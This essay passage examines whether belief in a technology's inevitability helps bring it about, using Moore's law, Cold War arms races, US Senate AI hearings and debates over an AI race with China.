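The standard example from technology is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's forecast about the number of components on a chip. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that steady trends in technology last partly because people in the industry expect them to last and invest accordingly. A chip factory needs printing machines, silicon wafers and design software from different companies, which must start work years before they can sell anything. A supplier loses sales if it is ready too early or too late. If the companies all trust the same forecast, they can aim for the same year. From the early 1990s the American chip industry published roadmaps that served this purpose.

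Van Lente (1993) argues in *Promising technology* that promises about a technology turn into requirements. Once engineers have said that something is possible and that rivals are working on it, failing to deliver it looks like falling behind. Van Lente and Arie Rip later applied this idea to Moore's law. In another of van Lente's cases, high-definition television, expectations helped to create an international race but couldn't make the European design succeed. European firms and governments spent years on a partly analogue system and abandoned it in 1993 because digital television was overtaking it.

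Moore came to think that his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", according to Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. But in Mollick's (2006) history, belief played a smaller part, at least early on. Moore told Mollick he doubted that anyone was planning their business around his 1975 forecast. Yet in the decade before that forecast, the number of components per chip had doubled about every year, faster than after the law became famous.

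The trend also looked smoother in hindsight than it had been. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he found none on sale that came close to what factories could make. Robert Noyce, his Intel co-founder, used the same graph in two widely read articles in 1977 without that explanation.

Mollick thinks Japanese competition was a key factor in keeping up the pace. Around 1980, American firms tried advanced techniques on the next generation of memory chips and ran into delays. When they had the market to themselves, such delays would have held back the whole generation. But Japanese firms improved their existing design and started selling almost two years earlier. After that, a firm that fell behind the usual pace lost its customers. The Japanese firms had caught up with American technology through a joint research programme, to which their government contributed about $250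 million. So Japanese industrial policy helped keep the pace steady, along with competition and physics.

Competition and belief can work together, since a firm that fears its rivals needs some idea of how fast they will move. But a shared timetable can't overcome every technical problem. Intel planned to start selling its ten-nanometre chips in about 2016 but didn't ship them in large numbers until 2019, even though the whole industry knew the schedule.

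A determinist can say that people believed in Moore's law because they could see that continuing it would be profitable. To show that the belief itself had an effect, we would need to compare companies or countries that had the same opportunity but different expectations, to see whether they acted differently and got different results. The chip industry offers few such comparisons because nearly everyone in it expected the same thing.

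Google was better placed than OpenAI to build large language models, but OpenAI's leaders were more confident that models would keep improving as they got bigger, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020. Their confidence probably contributed to this, but it was confidence in a method, and they could have made the same bet without thinking that AI was inevitable.

Belief in inevitability had much less effect when the opportunity was missing. In 1982 the Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason. The United States and Britain feared losing the lead and soon started large programmes of their own. None of the three programmes produced the intelligent machines their planners had hoped for.

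### Inevitability in AI politics

Fisher and Severini argue that if artificial general intelligence becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believe it is. They credit the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge with first noticing the competitive pressure behind this. In 1993, he argued that the advantages of superhuman machines were so great that people would do anything to build them first.

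They also describe how belief can be mistaken for evidence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied on surveys of experts to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Only 31% of those invited replied to the more recent survey, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the surveyors had run. People who attend such conferences probably take the prospect of human-level AI more seriously than their colleagues do.

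Fisher and Severini's argument is historical and philosophical, and they don't test whether believers act differently from sceptics who face the same incentives. The failure of the Fifth Generation project suggests that competitors' belief in a technology is not enough to bring it about. Belief may matter more once the technology works well enough to reward investment.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. One of the three main themes it identifies is that nobody can stop AI. William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going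 to happen", and compared AI development to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Leach concludes that this sense of inevitability directly affected how senators saw their role in regulating AI.

These quotations are good evidence that senators and industry witnesses talked about AI in similar ways, but weak evidence that the witnesses persuaded the senators. Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker wasn't repeating Dally's testimony. Blumenthal made his remark at the second hearing, where two of the three witnesses had signed a public letter calling for a pause. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley also proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most powerful models, so he didn't think rules were pointless. To show influence, a study would have to compare senators' views before and after the testimony, or with those of colleagues who hadn't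 heard it.

Leach also sees a contradiction in the industry's testimony, because witnesses called AI inevitable but warned that heavy regulation would stall it. Both claims could be true if AI is certain to be developed somewhere but the United States could lose its lead, as Dally feared.

Critics of the industry may think in a similar way. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three texts:

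- The investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" presents technology and free markets as the only route to prosperity.
- A statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligence will probably wipe out humanity unless governments stop its development.
- The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's present harms, asks researchers to put the needs of marginalised communities first and to refuse to build harmful systems.

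Oldenburg and Papyshev find deterministic assumptions in all three texts, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt the solution it recommends. But one text is a small sample of any movement, and their definition of determinism is too broad. A doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient who doesn't take antibiotics is not a determinist. MIRI and DAIR make similar conditional claims, and both want people to prevent what they predict. Merton knew that a forecast can prevent what it predicts, as when farmers hear that there will be too much wheat and plant less. MIRI hopes that its warning will work the same way.

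Members of the public who think AI is unstoppable may be less willing to support limits on it. Research on climate change suggests that such beliefs could matter. In "Americans Experience a False Social Reality" (2022), Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber reported that 66 to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but that people on average guessed only 37 to 43% did. Peter Andre and colleagues found in "Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change" (2024) that Americans gave more to a climate charity after learning how many others wanted to act.

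Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI by telling a random half of the participants that experts consider AI unstoppable, then comparing the two groups' support for regulation. The result is hard to predict, because some people might give up on rules while others might want stricter ones for a technology they now expect to live with.

### Imaginary races

In "Are You Really in a Race?" (2022), Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, gives two warnings from the nuclear age. The first is about the physicist Leo Szilard. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the next year Szilard got Albert Einstein to warn President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. The fear was reasonable, but in 1942 German officials decided against a full-scale attempt. The Americans didn't find this out until late 1944, when their own project was close to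 success, and they continued it. The Soviet Union, which had spies in the American project, tested its own bomb in 1949.

Belfield's other example is the missile gap. In his 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy said that the United States was falling behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, and some Air Force officers thought the Soviets had hundreds. According to Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans, satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviets had four, while the United States had about forty. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 long-range missiles too.

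Neither belief came true exactly as Merton described. Germany never built the bomb that Szilard feared, but his fear helped to start an arms race with the Soviet Union. The Soviet lead in missiles was imaginary, but the American response to it left the Soviet Union with a real gap to close. A determinist can reply that two hostile superpowers would have built bombs and missiles eventually. They probably would have, but it might have been later or in smaller numbers.

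Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks talk of an AI race could do similar damage. In "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018), he and Stephen Cave warned that it could make cooperation harder and encourage developers to cut corners, even if nobody was racing yet. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), he argued that there was little evidence that China's government was in an all-out race to build superintelligence, and that the story of such a race came mainly from the United States.

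Outsiders can't be sure of this, because governments can hide their plans and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek openly aim to build general AI. But his worry that the belief could fulfil itself is plausible. American officials justify restrictions on chip sales partly by the need to stay ahead of China, and those restrictions push China to compete harder. Belfield's cases suggest that governments should keep checking whether their rival is still racing, since the Americans in 1942 had good reasons to believe theirs was, shortly before that stopped being true.

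### Who gains from the claim

Critics often point out that people who call technology inevitable benefit from saying so. *Prophets of Inevitability* (MIT Technology Review, 1998) argues that forecasters gain lecture fees and book contracts, while their audiences get the comfort of thinking that the future is already decided and has a place for them. The essay also argues that refrigerators run on electricity rather than gas because the power industry influenced consumers, not because electricity was bound to win. In AI, Nvidia benefits if lawmakers think limits are futile, and Mechanize's founders, who are hiring, benefit if the claim of inevitability attracts recruits.

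Such motives explain why people make the claim but don't show that it is false. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that AI is unstoppable, and a chip company's executive tells you that it is. If he would say so 90% of the time whether or not it was true, you should stay at 50%. If he would say so 90% of the time when it was true but only 45% of the time when it was false, you should move to 67%. A motive to exaggerate makes a person's claim weaker evidence, but it never makes it evidence for the opposite.

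It also doesn't affect arguments that others can check. Dally told the senators that AI software can go anywhere in the world "at the press of a button". That is true of software, whoever says it, but not of the chips his company designs.

Some people who reject inevitability also have an interest in being believed, since those who sell safety advice, run campaigns or hope to regulate AI all benefit if the public thinks AI's development can still be changed.

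The *Prophets of Inevitability* essay urges readers to reject fatalistic language, partly because trends will probably become inescapable if everyone thinks they are. That is a good reason not to repeat the claim of inevitability carelessly, but a belief can have bad effects and still be true. If full automation can't be stopped, people who are persuaded that it can might lose years they could have spent deciding who will own the machines.
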